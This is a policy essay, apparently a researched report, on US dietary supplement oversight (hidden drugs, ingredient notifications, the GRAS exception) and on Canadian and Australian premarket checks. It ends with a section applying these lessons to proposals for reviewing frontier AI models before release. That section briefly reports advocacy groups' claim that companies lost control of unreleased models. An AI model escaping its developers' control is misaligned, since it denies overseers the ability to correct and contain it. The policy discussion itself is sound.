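A tejocote seller may not have known what was in the bottle, unlike someone who adds Viagra to a capsule. Dried root is easy to mistake for something else, and one supplier could have cheated several brands at once. A competent identity test before sale would have caught the substitution.

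### Would illegal sellers ignore premarket review too?

People who add prescription drugs to supplements are already ignoring the premarket review that drugs must pass. Requiring approval for supplements too wouldn't make them any more likely to follow the law.

European data also suggest that the problem isn't unique to the 1994 Act. From 2007 to 2014, European authorities reported 929 cases of hidden drugs in supplements, while the FDA reported 572, according to *Survey on Sildenafil, Tadalafil, and Vardenafil Concentrations in Food Supplements*. Amidžić, Banović Fuentes and colleagues (2023) searched the European alert system for 2011 to 2022 and found 235 records of Viagra-type drugs alone (*Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements*). But Europe has more people, the counts depend on how hard each authority looks, and European countries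 don't generally approve supplements one by one. Canada and Australia are a better comparison because they do check supplements before sale.

Review before sale could still make illegal products harder to sell, even if it deterred nobody from making them. If every lawful supplement had a number in a public register, Amazon or Walmart could automatically refuse any listing without a valid number. The FDA could have an unregistered product removed without buying it, testing it or proving it was risky, much as it stopped L-tryptophan by showing that nobody had approved it. The register would also name a responsible firm for each product, which the FDA couldn't do in its warnings about most of the tainted products it found from 2012 to 2016.

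In 2009, GAO recommended something close to this when it urged the FDA to seek the power to make supplement firms identify themselves and list their products every year. The existing registration system lists firms, not products, so a shop can't use it to look up a bottle, and many companies have apparently found they can skip registering.

The oleander table gives a rough idea of how far a check by retailers would reach. The FDA bought 12 of the 25 entries on Amazon, eBay or Etsy, where a rule about numbers could have an effect. The other 13 came from smaller websites. Most of these belonged to the sellers themselves, who would be unlikely to refuse their own products. Some marketplace sellers might give up if they lost access to the big marketplaces, while others would move to smaller websites.

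A register would not stop a registered firm from adding a drug. A&P Creations and Global Mix both issued recalls under their own names, so they could presumably have registered. A full licence would be harder to get because it requires evidence about the product, but a dishonest firm could submit a clean sample and sell something else, or print another product's licence number on its label. The only way to catch either fraud is to keep buying and testing products after they go on sale.

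A licence gives the firm something to lose. If Global Mix had needed one to sell tejocote, a regulator could have withdrawn the licence after the first recall and demanded proof of what was in the next batch before restoring it. Shops that checked licences would have had to stop selling the product in the meantime.

Honest firms would bear most of the cost, since tens of thousands of ordinary products would need numbers to expose the illegal ones. A simple register should cost little, perhaps a form and a fee. Requiring evidence of safety for each product would cost far more, and hidden drugs are a poor reason to require it, because the seller of a spiked capsule would leave the drug out of the application.

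## New ingredients: the premarket check that firms could avoid

The 1994 Act requires evidence of safety before sale only when a supplement contains a new dietary ingredient, meaning one that nobody marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994. Congress presumed that older ingredients were safe because people had been using them. The Natural Products Association's *FDA oversight of dietary supplements* cites this rule against critics who say the FDA can act only after sale. The trade group is right about the law for new ingredients, but in practice firms mostly decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them.

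### What a notification involves

At least 75 days before selling the product, the firm must send the FDA its grounds for concluding that the supplement "will reasonably be expected to be safe". The FDA's *Premarket Notification for a New Dietary Ingredient* (1997) established the procedure. The firm names the ingredient, states the dose and directions for use, and supplies a history of use or other evidence of safety. According to the agency's March 2024 guidance, reviewers assume that people of all ages will take the highest dose every day for life, unless the label restricts who takes the product or for how long. If the firm sends important new evidence during the 75 days, the period starts again.

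The FDA can either object to the notification or acknowledge it without objecting. McIntyre (2024), in *The FDA tried to call the dietary supplement industry's bluff*, lists the usual grounds for objecting: the evidence doesn't show that the product is safe, the substance isn't legally a dietary ingredient, or the notification is incomplete. She cites an analysis by AgencyIQ, which tracks the FDA for companies, that found the FDA objects to most of the notifications it receives.

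If the 75 days pass without a reply, the firm may start selling, but according to the FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide*, this doesn't mean the FDA has found the product safe. An acknowledgement isn't an approval either. In its standard letter, quoted by the consultancy CIRS Group, the FDA calls accepting a notification for filing "a procedural matter", so it can still act later if it learns of a danger.

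An objection doesn't stop sales by itself either. In 2012, the FDA objected to apoaequorin, the ingredient in a memory supplement called Prevagen. McIntyre found Prevagen still on the market in 2024, and the FDA had never acted on its objection. The agency has also objected several times to notifications for kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, but kratom remains widely available.

The penalty for not notifying looks much stronger. If the law required a notification and the firm didn't send one, the product is adulterated, which was the FDA's case against USPlabs over aegeline. But firms had several ways to argue that they had no duty to notify.

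### How firms avoided notifying

A firm doesn't have to notify the FDA about an ingredient that was on the American market before 15 October 1994. The FDA had no official list of those ingredients, so a firm could decide that an old catalogue was proof enough and sell the ingredient without telling anyone. If the FDA disagreed and the dispute went to court, the government would presumably have to show that nobody had sold the ingredient before the cut-off, which is very hard for an obscure herb.

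An old ingredient can also change greatly while keeping its name. In 2009 an FDA official told GAO that a firm might start selling an old ingredient as extremely small particles without notifying the agency, even though the risks of particles that small were unknown.

A separate exception covers new ingredients that are already in the food supply, as long as nobody has chemically altered the food. This is sensible for something people eat every day, but the same official worried about bitter orange, a traditional flavouring for marmalade. A firm could cite marmalade as its reason for skipping the notification, then sell a product that was 95 per cent synephrine, a powerful stimulant found in the fruit.

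The food exception became much wider because substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, don't need approval as food additives. A company can decide for itself that a substance is GRAS, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. A firm with a new supplement ingredient could therefore:

1. review the evidence, or pay experts to do so, and conclude that the ingredient is GRAS in a drink;
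2. sell the drink;
3. put the ingredient in capsules without notifying the FDA, because it is now in the food supply.

Critics call this the "GRAS loophole" and say that firms use the exception so widely that the rule has little effect. Long (2025), in *HHS GRAS proposal highlights importance of FDA enforcement*, defends the exception on behalf of the Natural Products Association. He argues that many responsible companies have used it lawfully and have shown that their ingredients are safe.

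The written standards support his point. According to GAO, a GRAS conclusion requires evidence of the same quantity and quality as approval of a food additive, and FDA and industry officials considered that stricter than the standard for new supplement ingredients. A firm that reviews its ingredient honestly under the GRAS standard may know more about it than one that sends the FDA a notification. But a strict standard gives much less protection when the company that wants to sell the product applies it. A GRAS conclusion about an ingredient in a drink also may not hold for the same ingredient in a capsule, because people may take a much larger dose.

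A company concluded that tara flour, a food ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree, was GRAS, and the FDA never received a notice about it. In 2022 the agency received about 400 adverse event reports associated with the flour, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026). The flour was in food, not a supplement, but a supplement firm could have avoided notifying the FDA by reaching the same kind of private conclusion.

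Firms could also avoid the food rules by calling a product a supplement. In August 2007 the FDA warned a company selling an iced tea mix with stevia, a sweet herb that the agency had not approved as a food additive because of safety concerns. The company kept the stevia and relabeled the mix as a dietary supplement, and GAO found it still on sale.

Firms had an incentive to use an exception whenever they could argue for one. A firm that notified the FDA had to wait 75 days before selling and would probably get an objection. Even if it didn't, the FDA's reply wouldn't say the product was safe. After 90 days, the firm's evidence became public, except for trade secrets, and competitors could read it. A competitor that used an exception could start selling at once without disclosing its evidence, even if it had none.

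### How many notifications are missing

The industry has annual sales of about $70 billion, but the FDA receives only dozens of notifications a year, according to Long. He works for a trade association that wants the FDA to enforce the rule more strictly, and he finds the number suspiciously low.

The growth in products seems to support him, but only weakly. GAO cites an industry estimate that the number of supplements on sale grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to about 75,000 in 2008, an average increase of roughly 5,000 a year. Most of these products surely contained only old ingredients and so needed no notification, as with another brand of vitamin C. If one in 50 had needed its own notification, the FDA should have received about 100 a year, which is not very different from the number it gets.

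The FDA's estimate is better evidence. In a draft published in 2022, the agency estimated that about 3,400 products should have had a notification but didn't. McIntyre repeats the figure without explaining how the FDA reached it. The agency has no list of products, so it can't simply have counted them. If the figure is roughly right and each product needed its own notification, the FDA would need more than 34 years to receive them all, even at 99 a year, the most that "dozens" could mean. But one notification can cover several products, so the number of missing notifications could be a good deal smaller.

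The estimate covers only products that broke the rule. It leaves out products that lawfully used the food exception, which firms don't have to report to anyone.

Food companies have had no duty to notify the FDA about GRAS substances, but many have done so. The agency has accepted more than 1,200 notices for review since 1998, and it estimates that companies are selling at least 1,000 other substances without a notice. So perhaps half of the substances went through the voluntary process. We can't use these figures to tell which system worked better, because they count substances and the supplement estimate counts products. But they suggest that a legal duty adds less than one might expect when firms can exempt themselves from it.

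### Guidance from 2011 to 2026

Some firms probably didn't realise they had to notify the FDA, because for years it didn't explain clearly who had to. GAO criticised the lack of guidance in 2000 and again in 2009, when a draft had been under legal review for more than a year. Congress then required the FDA to publish guidance, in the same food safety law that gave the agency the power to order recalls.

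The FDA published draft guidance in July 2011 on which ingredients count as new, when a firm has to notify the agency, and what evidence to send. After many comments, the agency replaced it in August 2016 with a revised draft of 102 pages. Guidance describes how the FDA reads the law and doesn't bind anyone, so even a final version would not have settled every dispute. But a firm could dismiss a draft more easily, and the guidance remained a draft for years.

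In May 2022 the FDA proposed to give firms that should have notified it about a new ingredient 180 days to do so, without acting against them for being late. Some firms had told it informally that they had the information ready but were afraid a late notification would attract attention. The offer didn't protect products that were unsafe or broke other rules. The Natural Products Association asked for a public hearing, which the FDA refused that July.

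The 180 days were to start only when the FDA published the final version, and two years later it still hadn't. McIntyre speculated that the agency wanted to fix its guidance before inviting thousands of notifications, and noted that it was also reorganising its supplement office. The delay gave firms a reason to wait, because a firm that came forward in 2023 would have been admitting a violation before the promised protection began.

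The FDA decided to finalise the 2016 draft in parts. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA NDI guidance* reported that the agency thought smaller documents would be more manageable. The first part, published in March 2024, covered procedures and deadlines.

In October 2026 the FDA published final guidance on how firms should show what an ingredient is and that people can take it safely. *NDI notifications* (Daniells, 2026) reports that the guidance favours judging safety case by case, accepts alternative test methods, and makes specific recommendations for plants and probiotics. The guidance also suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a documented history of safe use. The industry liked the flexibility but doubted that some recommendations were practical.

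The 25-year benchmark is a reasonable way to avoid requiring new trials for familiar ingredients, although rare harms can go unnoticed even after long use. An ingredient first sold in 2000, too late to count as old, could now meet the benchmark on length of use alone.

More guidance is still to come. The drafts also covered which ingredients are new and when a firm must notify, and these questions appear to remain open. They matter most for whether firms avoid the check, because better advice on preparing a notification doesn't help if a firm thinks it can skip one.

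The FDA is also reconsidering which substances can be supplement ingredients. The law includes a catch-all category for a "dietary substance" that people use to supplement the diet, and the FDA held a public meeting about its scope on 27 March 2026. Masterson (2026) reported in *FDA reexamining dietary substance definition as industry seeks clarity on novel ingredients* that the head of the agency's supplement office said in October that it was reexamining its interpretation. A broader reading would let firms notify the FDA about some novel ingredients that it now rejects because they fall outside the definition. This could bring more ingredients to the FDA's attention, but it would also allow more of them to be sold without approval.

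### The proposed rule on self-declared safety

On 11 August 2026 the FDA proposed making GRAS notices mandatory. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told the agency in March 2025 to look into stopping firms from introducing GRAS substances without notice. The FDA is taking comments on the proposal until 9 December 2026, and firms would have to start sending full notices about 20 months after it publishes a final rule.

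Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that a company would have to notify the FDA, but could sell the substance before doing so and while the agency reviewed it. Failing to notify wouldn't by itself make the food unlawful. The FDA would only consider that failure when choosing which substances to examine after sale.

| Route | Must the firm notify the FDA? | Can it sell without approval? | What happens if it doesn't notify? |
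|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive | Yes, by applying for approval | No | The food is unlawful |
| New supplement ingredient | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, after 75 days | The supplement is unlawful |
| GRAS substance, current rule | No | Yes | Nothing |
| GRAS substance, proposed rule | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes | The FDA may examine the substance sooner |

At present, a firm that has sent the FDA a voluntary notice can ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice and keep selling. Under the proposal, a firm that did this would no longer have met its duty to notify.

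Substances already on sale would face easier requirements. Within a year of the rule taking effect, a company could send the FDA the substance's name, its uses and proof that it was already on the market, without explaining why it is safe. The FDA would publish a list of these submissions and get its first broad view of what companies have been adding to food on their own authority. The whole rule would be fairly cheap, at about $10.5 million a year by the FDA's estimate.

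The FDA says it has no power to require approval of GRAS substances, because Congress exempted them. At a webinar in October, officials repeated that the rule would preserve the exemption (Sherman 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Even so, Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*). Kennedy has asked Congress to give the agency more authority.

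Trade groups were divided on the proposal. *Associations Respond to Mandatory GRAS Notification Proposal* (Barbanel, 2026) quotes the American Herbal Products Association welcoming the FDA's acceptance of GRAS as a route to market, including for supplement ingredients. The Council for Responsible Nutrition supported more transparency but objected to having the FDA evaluate every new GRAS conclusion, saying this would add cost and delay without necessarily improving safety.

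The rule wouldn't remove the food exception for supplements, so a firm could still put a new ingredient in a drink first and in capsules later. But the FDA would be more likely to know about the drink and could ask questions before the capsules became popular.

### Product listing or premarket approval

In 2009, GAO recommended a broader reform, a mandatory product list. Drug makers already have to register their products and active ingredients. GAO pointed out that without a list, the FDA may not notice when a firm changes a product's formula but keeps its name. If an ingredient turned out to be dangerous, the agency could also use the list to find other products that contained it.

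The Natural Products Association notes that the FDA can already consult a government database of more than 205,000 supplement labels. But the database includes products that are no longer sold, so the agency can't use it to determine what is on the market today.

Listing would also make it harder for firms to avoid notification without being noticed. The FDA could compare the listed ingredients with the notifications it had received and ask firms to explain the gaps. A dishonest firm could leave an ingredient off the list, as it can leave one off the label, but a firm that openly used a doubtful exception would have to defend it.

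The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, wants to go much further. Its position paper of 14 July 2026 called on Congress to require "evidence-based review, registration, and approval" of all supplements, including those already on sale. Food Safety Magazine's *U.S. Physicians Urge Regulatory Reform of FDA Dietary Supplement Oversight* (2026) reports that the college also wanted mandatory quality standards, stronger recall powers, a public database of products and better reporting of harm. The college cited 79,071 adverse event reports from 2004 to 2021.

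The trade associations rejected approval before sale. In Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition argues that the worst problems the physicians' paper describes, such as hidden drugs and fraudulent marketing, are already illegal. It supports a product registry and wants Congress to give the FDA more money for enforcement. Daniel Fabricant, who heads the Natural Products Association and used to run the FDA's supplement division, says that the physicians' plan would raise prices and limit access to safe products, and that the FDA can already assess new ingredients.

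The Council is right about hidden drugs, but its argument is weaker for new ingredients. Better enforcement would catch firms that ignored the duty to notify, but not those that lawfully use the food exception. Fabricant's reply has the same weakness, since the FDA can assess a new ingredient before sale only if someone notifies it.

Cost is the best objection to the physicians' proposal. They estimate that as many as 100,000 supplements may be on the market. If the FDA spent one working day on each, it would need more than 400 reviewers for a year, far more than its supplement office could afford. The FDA could greatly reduce the work by reviewing ingredients instead of products, and by starting with stimulants and leaving vitamin C until last. The Council's spokesman also objected to requiring proof of "drug-like efficacy" for supplements, according to Stern (2026), in *‘Not prescription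 drugs’*. But Congress could require evidence of safety alone, as it does for food additives.

Congress could close the loophole for new ingredients without requiring approval of every supplement. How well a partial check works depends on who decides which products must go through it, and the same problem affects the thresholds that determine which AI models a law covers. Supplement sellers made that decision themselves, in private. Congress could keep the exceptions but require a firm to tell the FDA, before selling a new ingredient, which exception it was using and why. Most of these explanations would probably need little attention, so the FDA could spend its time on cases like a stimulant whose only history of use was in marmalade.

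## Canada and Australia: similar products with checks before sale

Most American supplements never went through premarket review, so the American record alone can't show what such review would have changed. Shops in Canada and Australia sell much the same vitamins, herbs and diet pills, but both countries require some kind of check before sale.

| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
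| What the regulator reviews before sale | New ingredients, if the firm sends a notification | Evidence of safety and benefit for every product | Ingredients, which it then adds to a permitted list |
| What the firm decides or declares for itself | Whether it has to notify | That its factory follows manufacturing standards | That its product meets all the rules |
| Public register of products | None | Every licensed product, on sale or not | Every listed product |

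### The Canadian product licence

Since 2004, a firm has needed a licence from Health Canada, the federal health department, before selling a "natural health product", a legal category that includes vitamins, minerals, herbs, probiotics, homeopathic remedies and some toothpastes. To apply, the firm lists the ingredients and sends evidence that the product is safe and does what the label claims. Health Canada considers a product safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people follow the directions. An approved product gets a number, which the firm must print on the label.

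The evidence doesn't have to include a new trial. CHFA's *NHP Regulations*, a trade association's guide, mentions clinical trials, published articles, traditional use and standard reference books on medicines. A firm can also rely on Health Canada's monographs, which set out accepted uses, doses and warnings for many common ingredients.

The factory needs a separate site licence, and this check was much weaker. The company declared in writing that it followed good manufacturing practices, such as keeping equipment clean and testing what it made. Health Canada inspected drug factories, but not supplement factories, before their products went on sale.

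### The 2021 audit

*Natural Health Products*, an April 2021 federal audit by Canada's Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, found that Health Canada had approved products on appropriate evidence of safety. Most of the problems it found were in factories and with products already on the market.

The auditors examined 25 of the 250 site licences that Health Canada had approved between 2017 and 2019. For 13 of the sites, the department had relied on other inspections, such as those of drug production, but for 10 of them it had no evidence that the inspectors had looked at the supplement lines. For each of the other 12, it had failed to check at least one important item, such as test results or the quality manager's qualifications. So it had reasonable assurance about three of the 25 sites. Even after their first renewal, 17 of the 25 companies hadn't supplied full test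 results showing that their products contained the right ingredients in the right amounts, without contamination.

Health Canada inspected 46 sites between 2017 and 2019, about 6 per cent of licensed companies, and found quality problems at every one. The risks at nearly half were serious enough for it to take regulatory action, which included cancelling seven site licences. It had chosen some sites at random and others because they had poor records or made sterile products, so the share with serious risks is probably lower across the whole industry. But selection is unlikely to explain why all 46 had problems. In the United States, where factories don't need a licence, inspectors found problems at 73 per cent of the supplement firms they visited in 2011. Inspectors in the two countries may count problems differently, so these figures don't show that Canadian factories were worse, but they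 also give no sign that licensing had made them better.

The auditors also looked up 75 licensed products on Canadian websites. They judged 88 per cent of the advertisements and 56 per cent of the labels misleading. Some labels made fat-burning claims that Health Canada hadn't authorised, or gave the wrong dose. One recommended its product for children aged three and over, though Health Canada had approved it only for adolescents and adults. Other faults were milder, such as warnings in tiny print. Health Canada had reviewed the wording in the application but didn't routinely check what firms printed afterwards.

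Licensing didn't keep out sellers who never applied. The auditors looked for 61 products that testing organisations suspected of containing undeclared drugs or other dangerous substances, and found 38 of them on sale online in Canada without a licence. Because the auditors only looked for products already under suspicion, the figure doesn't show how common such products are, but it does show they were easy to buy.

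A licensed product could contain hidden drugs too. In April 2017, Health Canada learned that someone had gone to hospital after taking one or more of three products from the same importer. A poison centre had tested them and found drugs that could cause miscarriages. The department seized the stock in May and confirmed the drugs in one product in August, but in December its inspectors found that some of the seized stock was missing. Health Canada suspended all three licences and cancelled the contaminated product's licence in June 2018. In October 2020, the company was still selling that product on its Canadian website.

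At the time, Health Canada couldn't order a recall of a natural health product, and the maximum fine was C$5,000. Its record was better than this case suggests. It opened 40 cases of serious health risk from 2017 to 2019 and got the products off the market in 36 of them, although confirming this took almost three months on average. Products in seven of the 36 cases later returned to the market.

Health Canada (2021) responded that the country had "one of the best regulatory systems in the world" for these products. That may well be true of the approval step, but the department accepted all of the audit's recommendations about the rest of the system.

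### Changes since the audit

Health Canada first tried out proper inspections in a pilot from March 2021 to March 2022. It inspected 36 companies, chosen by risk, which were about 4 per cent of those with site licences. It did 16 of the inspections entirely remotely because of the pandemic. Health Canada's *Evaluation of the pilot natural health products good manufacturing practices inspection program* reports problems at all 36 companies. At 15 of them, the problems were serious enough for the department to suspend licences or warn that it might.

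Twelve of those 15 companies then sent in adequate plans to fix the problems, and one of the 12 let its site licence expire. The threat to their licences seems to have made firms take the problems seriously, which many FDA warning letters have failed to do.

The pilot led to routine on-site inspections, according to NutraIngredients' *What Health Canada's revised GMP guide signals for industry* (2026). Health Canada now publishes the results in its database, *Natural health product inspections*, but says there that it has inspected only a portion of the licensed sites.

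In 2023 Parliament gave Health Canada the power to order recalls and require new warnings on labels. It also made the penalties match those for drugs, which the audit had said carried a maximum fine of $5 million. Many firms objected, and a private member's bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Food and Drugs Act (natural health products)* (2025), would have exempted supplements from the new rules. The BC Humanist Association's *Humanists tell Health Committee to retain science and health protections* reports that poison centres and pharmacists opposed the bill. Morin's *Projet de loi C-224* (2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that the bill no longer contained the exemption, so the recall power looks likely to survive.

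Health Canada has had less success with its rules for clearer labels. It adopted them in 2022, but firms struggled to fit all the required information on the packaging. Firms now have until June 2028 to comply, and Health Canada plans to loosen the rules before then, according to its *Natural Health Products Labelling Requirements Compliance Extension* (2026).

### What licensing costs firms

Reliable figures for how much money and time a typical Canadian firm spends getting a licence are hard to find. The application is free, whereas an application for an over-the-counter drug cost between $1,616 and $400,288 at the time of the audit. Health Canada has proposed charging fees for supplements too, and NutraIngredients' *Regulatory update on dietary supplements* (2024) warned that these would raise costs significantly. According to evidence published by the House of Commons of Canada, a small-business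 federation told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that new licensing requirements, fees and labelling rules kept arriving bit by bit and would affect nearly 2,000 of its members. In June 2026 the government said it would finish simplifying the rules before charging any fees.

Because licence applications are free, companies applied for products they hadn't developed yet. Health Canada estimates that only about half of the 91,000 products it had licensed by 2021 ever reached the market. The department gets about 12,000 applications a year, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026). Even a modest fee would probably discourage applications for undeveloped products and shorten the wait for other applicants.

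Review can be quick when the department makes it a priority. In April and May 2020 it licensed more than 2,500 hand sanitisers, which count as natural health products in Canada. It temporarily waived some requirements to do so, and the auditors thought it had taken due care. But hand sanitisers are among the simplest of these products, and a novel stimulant should take longer to review.

Licensing hasn't stopped the industry from growing. Health Canada estimates that sales rose from $4.3 billion in 2007 to $13.2 billion in 2021. Sales might have grown faster without licensing, and some small firms may have given up on products that would have been safe.

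Strict rules could also push people to buy unlicensed products from abroad. This is a serious concern because those buyers would lose the protection of any Canadian check. In a survey for the audit, only 2 per cent of respondents said they bought mostly from foreign websites. This suggests no large shift to foreign sellers, although the respondents may not have been typical and online shopping has grown since.

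### Australia's permitted ingredients

Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does far less work on each product. A firm can sell most vitamins and herbal remedies as "listed medicines" without the TGA checking them first. The firm must use only ingredients that the TGA has already approved for such medicines and choose its health claims from a permitted list. It must also certify that the product meets the rules and that the firm holds evidence for its claims.

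An Australian firm can't skip the check by deciding for itself that an ingredient is old enough or safe enough, as American firms have done to avoid notifying the FDA about new ingredients. If the ingredient isn't on the list, the firm has to apply.

Approving ingredients rather than whole products requires few reviews. TGA's *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026) records that in the year to June 2025 the agency completed eight applications for new ingredients and approved six, while firms listed 2,143 new products. Canada receives its 12,000 applications because it reviews each product. But a combination of separately approved ingredients can be more dangerous than its parts, as the FDA feared with ephedra and caffeine.

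Products with riskier ingredients or stronger claims need a full evaluation of safety, quality and benefit, which can take up to 210 working days. The TGA completed only four applications for new products of this kind in 2024-25. Most firms evidently prefer to make products that qualify for the quick route. This is good for safety if they leave out a risky ingredient, but it also means the TGA relies on firms' own declarations for nearly every product on sale.

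The TGA also checks for one specific danger. Firms using herbal ingredients that may contain toxic aristolochic acids need clearance for each batch before selling it. The agency granted 22 clearances in 2024-25. A similar US rule for tejocote might have caught the yellow oleander.

### What the TGA finds after listing

The TGA completed 131 compliance reviews of listed medicines in 2024-25 and reached a compliance decision on 123 products. It found breaches in 71 of them, or 58 per cent, down from 72 per cent the year before.

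The TGA used complaints, referrals and other intelligence to choose products where it expected to find problems, so these figures don't show that most Australian supplements break the rules. A breach may also be a faulty label or a claim without enough evidence, rather than anything harmful in the product. The fall from 72 to 58 per cent could just reflect a different choice of products.

The TGA's weekly scan of new listings gives a better clue to the general rate. In 2024-25 it covered 2,137 listings, nearly all of that year's total, and produced 171 signs of possible breaches, or about eight for every 100 listings. This isn't a failure rate either, since one sign can involve several products and some signs will have turned out not to be breaches. The scan also checks only what the firm entered in the register, so it can't detect a contaminated capsule. To learn how often products are contaminated,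 the TGA would need to buy and test a random sample.

The 123 reviews covered less than 1 per cent of listings. The TGA was in contact with firms about 698 listings in 2024-25, which it gives as 4 per cent of the total. That implies a total of between 15,500 and 20,000.

When the TGA found a breach, it had strong leverage over the firm. Of the 71 products, 35 stayed on the register after the firm fixed the problem. Firms withdrew another 32 after the TGA contacted them, and the agency cancelled the other four. By contrast, FDA warning letters about prohibited stimulants seldom led to a recall, though many of the Australian breaches were probably easier to fix. Taking a product off the register doesn't retrieve bottles already sold, and the TGA recorded only five recalls and similar market actions for listed medicines that year.

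### Are Canadian or Australian supplements safer?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of harm or contamination in the United States, Canada and Australia that adjusts for how many people take supplements and which ones they take. *A Comparison of Current Regulatory Frameworks for Nutraceuticals* (Blaze, 2021) compares the rules in those countries and Japan, but not the rates of harm or contamination.

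The closest available comparison is *Regulatory alerts for dietary supplements in Canada and the United States, 2005-13*, which counted official warnings. Health Canada issued more than 80 per cent of them, although Canada has roughly a ninth of the population of the United States. Health Canada was probably readier to publish warnings, and it also follows up alerts from foreign regulators, so the counts don't show that Canadian supplements were more dangerous. The most common reason for an alert was a hidden drug, and the products were mostly for sex, weight loss and muscle building, much as in the FDA's records.

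So we don't know whether premarket review has made Canadians or Australians safer. It could have prevented a lot of harm by keeping out dangerous ingredients, but we couldn't tell from these figures.

### What review changes by itself

Reviewing documents can stop a firm from openly selling an ingredient with poor evidence of safety, but the Canadian audit shows fairly clearly that document review can't replace factory inspections and product tests.

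A licence gives the regulator a firm to hold responsible and a permission it can withdraw, but flaws in the Canadian register limited its usefulness. It included tens of thousands of products that nobody sold, and fewer than 5 per cent of licence holders had told Health Canada which factory made their product, although the law required them to. The product list that GAO wants for the United States would need regular updates to avoid the same problems.

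Online shops can't fully rely on Canada's licence numbers to screen out illegal products. More than a quarter of the 75 licensed products in the audit didn't show a number on the website, because the law requires it only on the packaging. Canada could fix this at little expense by requiring the number online too.

Health Canada now plans to reduce the burden on products that follow one of its monographs, which would bring its system closer to Australia's. This seems sensible, since another review of an ordinary vitamin C tablet is unlikely to reveal much. The effect on Canadians' safety will depend largely on whether the department uses the time it saves to inspect factories.

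## The dispute over reviewing AI models before release

People in the US debate over frontier AI disagree about whether a company should have to pass a check before releasing a model, and whether the government should be able to stop a release. Hardly anyone objects to also monitoring models after release.

Both sides compare reviewing AI models before release with FDA drug approval. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Castro quotes both remarks in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a piece opposing such a requirement that he wrote for the Center for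 Data Innovation, a think tank.

### Objections to approval

Castro thinks the comparison with drugs is wrong because a drug goes into someone's body, while a model produces information, which makes it more like software or a book. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication, but it doesn't require publishers to get permission first. This argument is fair for a chatbot's answers but weaker for a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software and break in, because breaking in isn't speech, whether a person or a model does it. Castro accepts that such attacks are a real danger, but he blames insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before AI, and wants the government to focus on fixing it.

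He also argues that government review is slow. Safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, he says, while AI companies often develop a model in months. Aircraft are an extreme comparison. A law can also set a deadline for the review, though it must then specify what happens if the reviewer misses it.

Castro's warning about political misuse is harder to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been in a dispute with the Department of War. He argues that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could have held up all the company's releases. An official could do plenty of damage without refusing approval, because a few months' delay matters if a model is out of date within a year.

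Castro's last main objection is that foreign developers would keep releasing models, and Americans could download the open-weight ones. If foreign models are close behind, blocking an American one delays a dangerous capability only until they catch up. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws the model can find.

Others would regulate how people use AI and the harm that results, rather than its release. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society more resilient to misuse, and against trying to limit who has powerful models. The same model can help an attacker break into a network and help its owner protect it, so there is a good case for regulating its use. But this approach relies on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the model, which often didn't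 happen with supplements. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy when the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

Castro wants Congress to give the federal testing centre more money and praises its voluntary work with AI companies, but he opposes giving the government power to withhold permission to release a model.

### Arguments for approval

One argument for requiring approval before release is that it makes companies produce evidence. In its 2024 study *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described the FDA's rules as a way of producing information about drugs as well as keeping bad ones off the market. Ephedra supplements needed no approval, so no firm had to run a trial like the one that later helped to justify the ban.

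The argument is weaker for AI, because the leading developers already test their models a great deal. Approval would add a decision by someone who doesn't profit from the release. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use or release them. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen were among the groups that signed the letter.

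The groups argued that companies hadn't been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models, so voluntary promises weren't enough. Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), writing that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed.

Both arguments support outside scrutiny, but neither by itself shows that outside reviewers need a veto over release. The case for a veto depends on how bad the worst harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. A regulator can recall a bad batch of vitamins, and most buyers will be fine. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, discovering this from the first attack would be too late to prevent serious harm.

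### How well drug approval fits AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum amount of experimentation, and the government then uses the results, at least in part, to decide whether to license the product. They concluded that a simple copy of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI, for four reasons.

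One difficulty with reviewing AI models before release is that it's hard to say what the product is. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose, but a developer can change a model by retraining it, connecting it to the internet or removing a safeguard. It is unclear how much has to change before the old test results stop applying.

The second reason is deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can't detect every side effect, but doctors know roughly what to measure. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, let alone assign each possibility a probability.

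AI can also harm people who have never used it, for example through a cyberattack, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it. A trial with volunteers would reveal little about the risk to people outside the trial. Finally, responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build products on the model, and their customers, so a licence for the developer covers only part of it.

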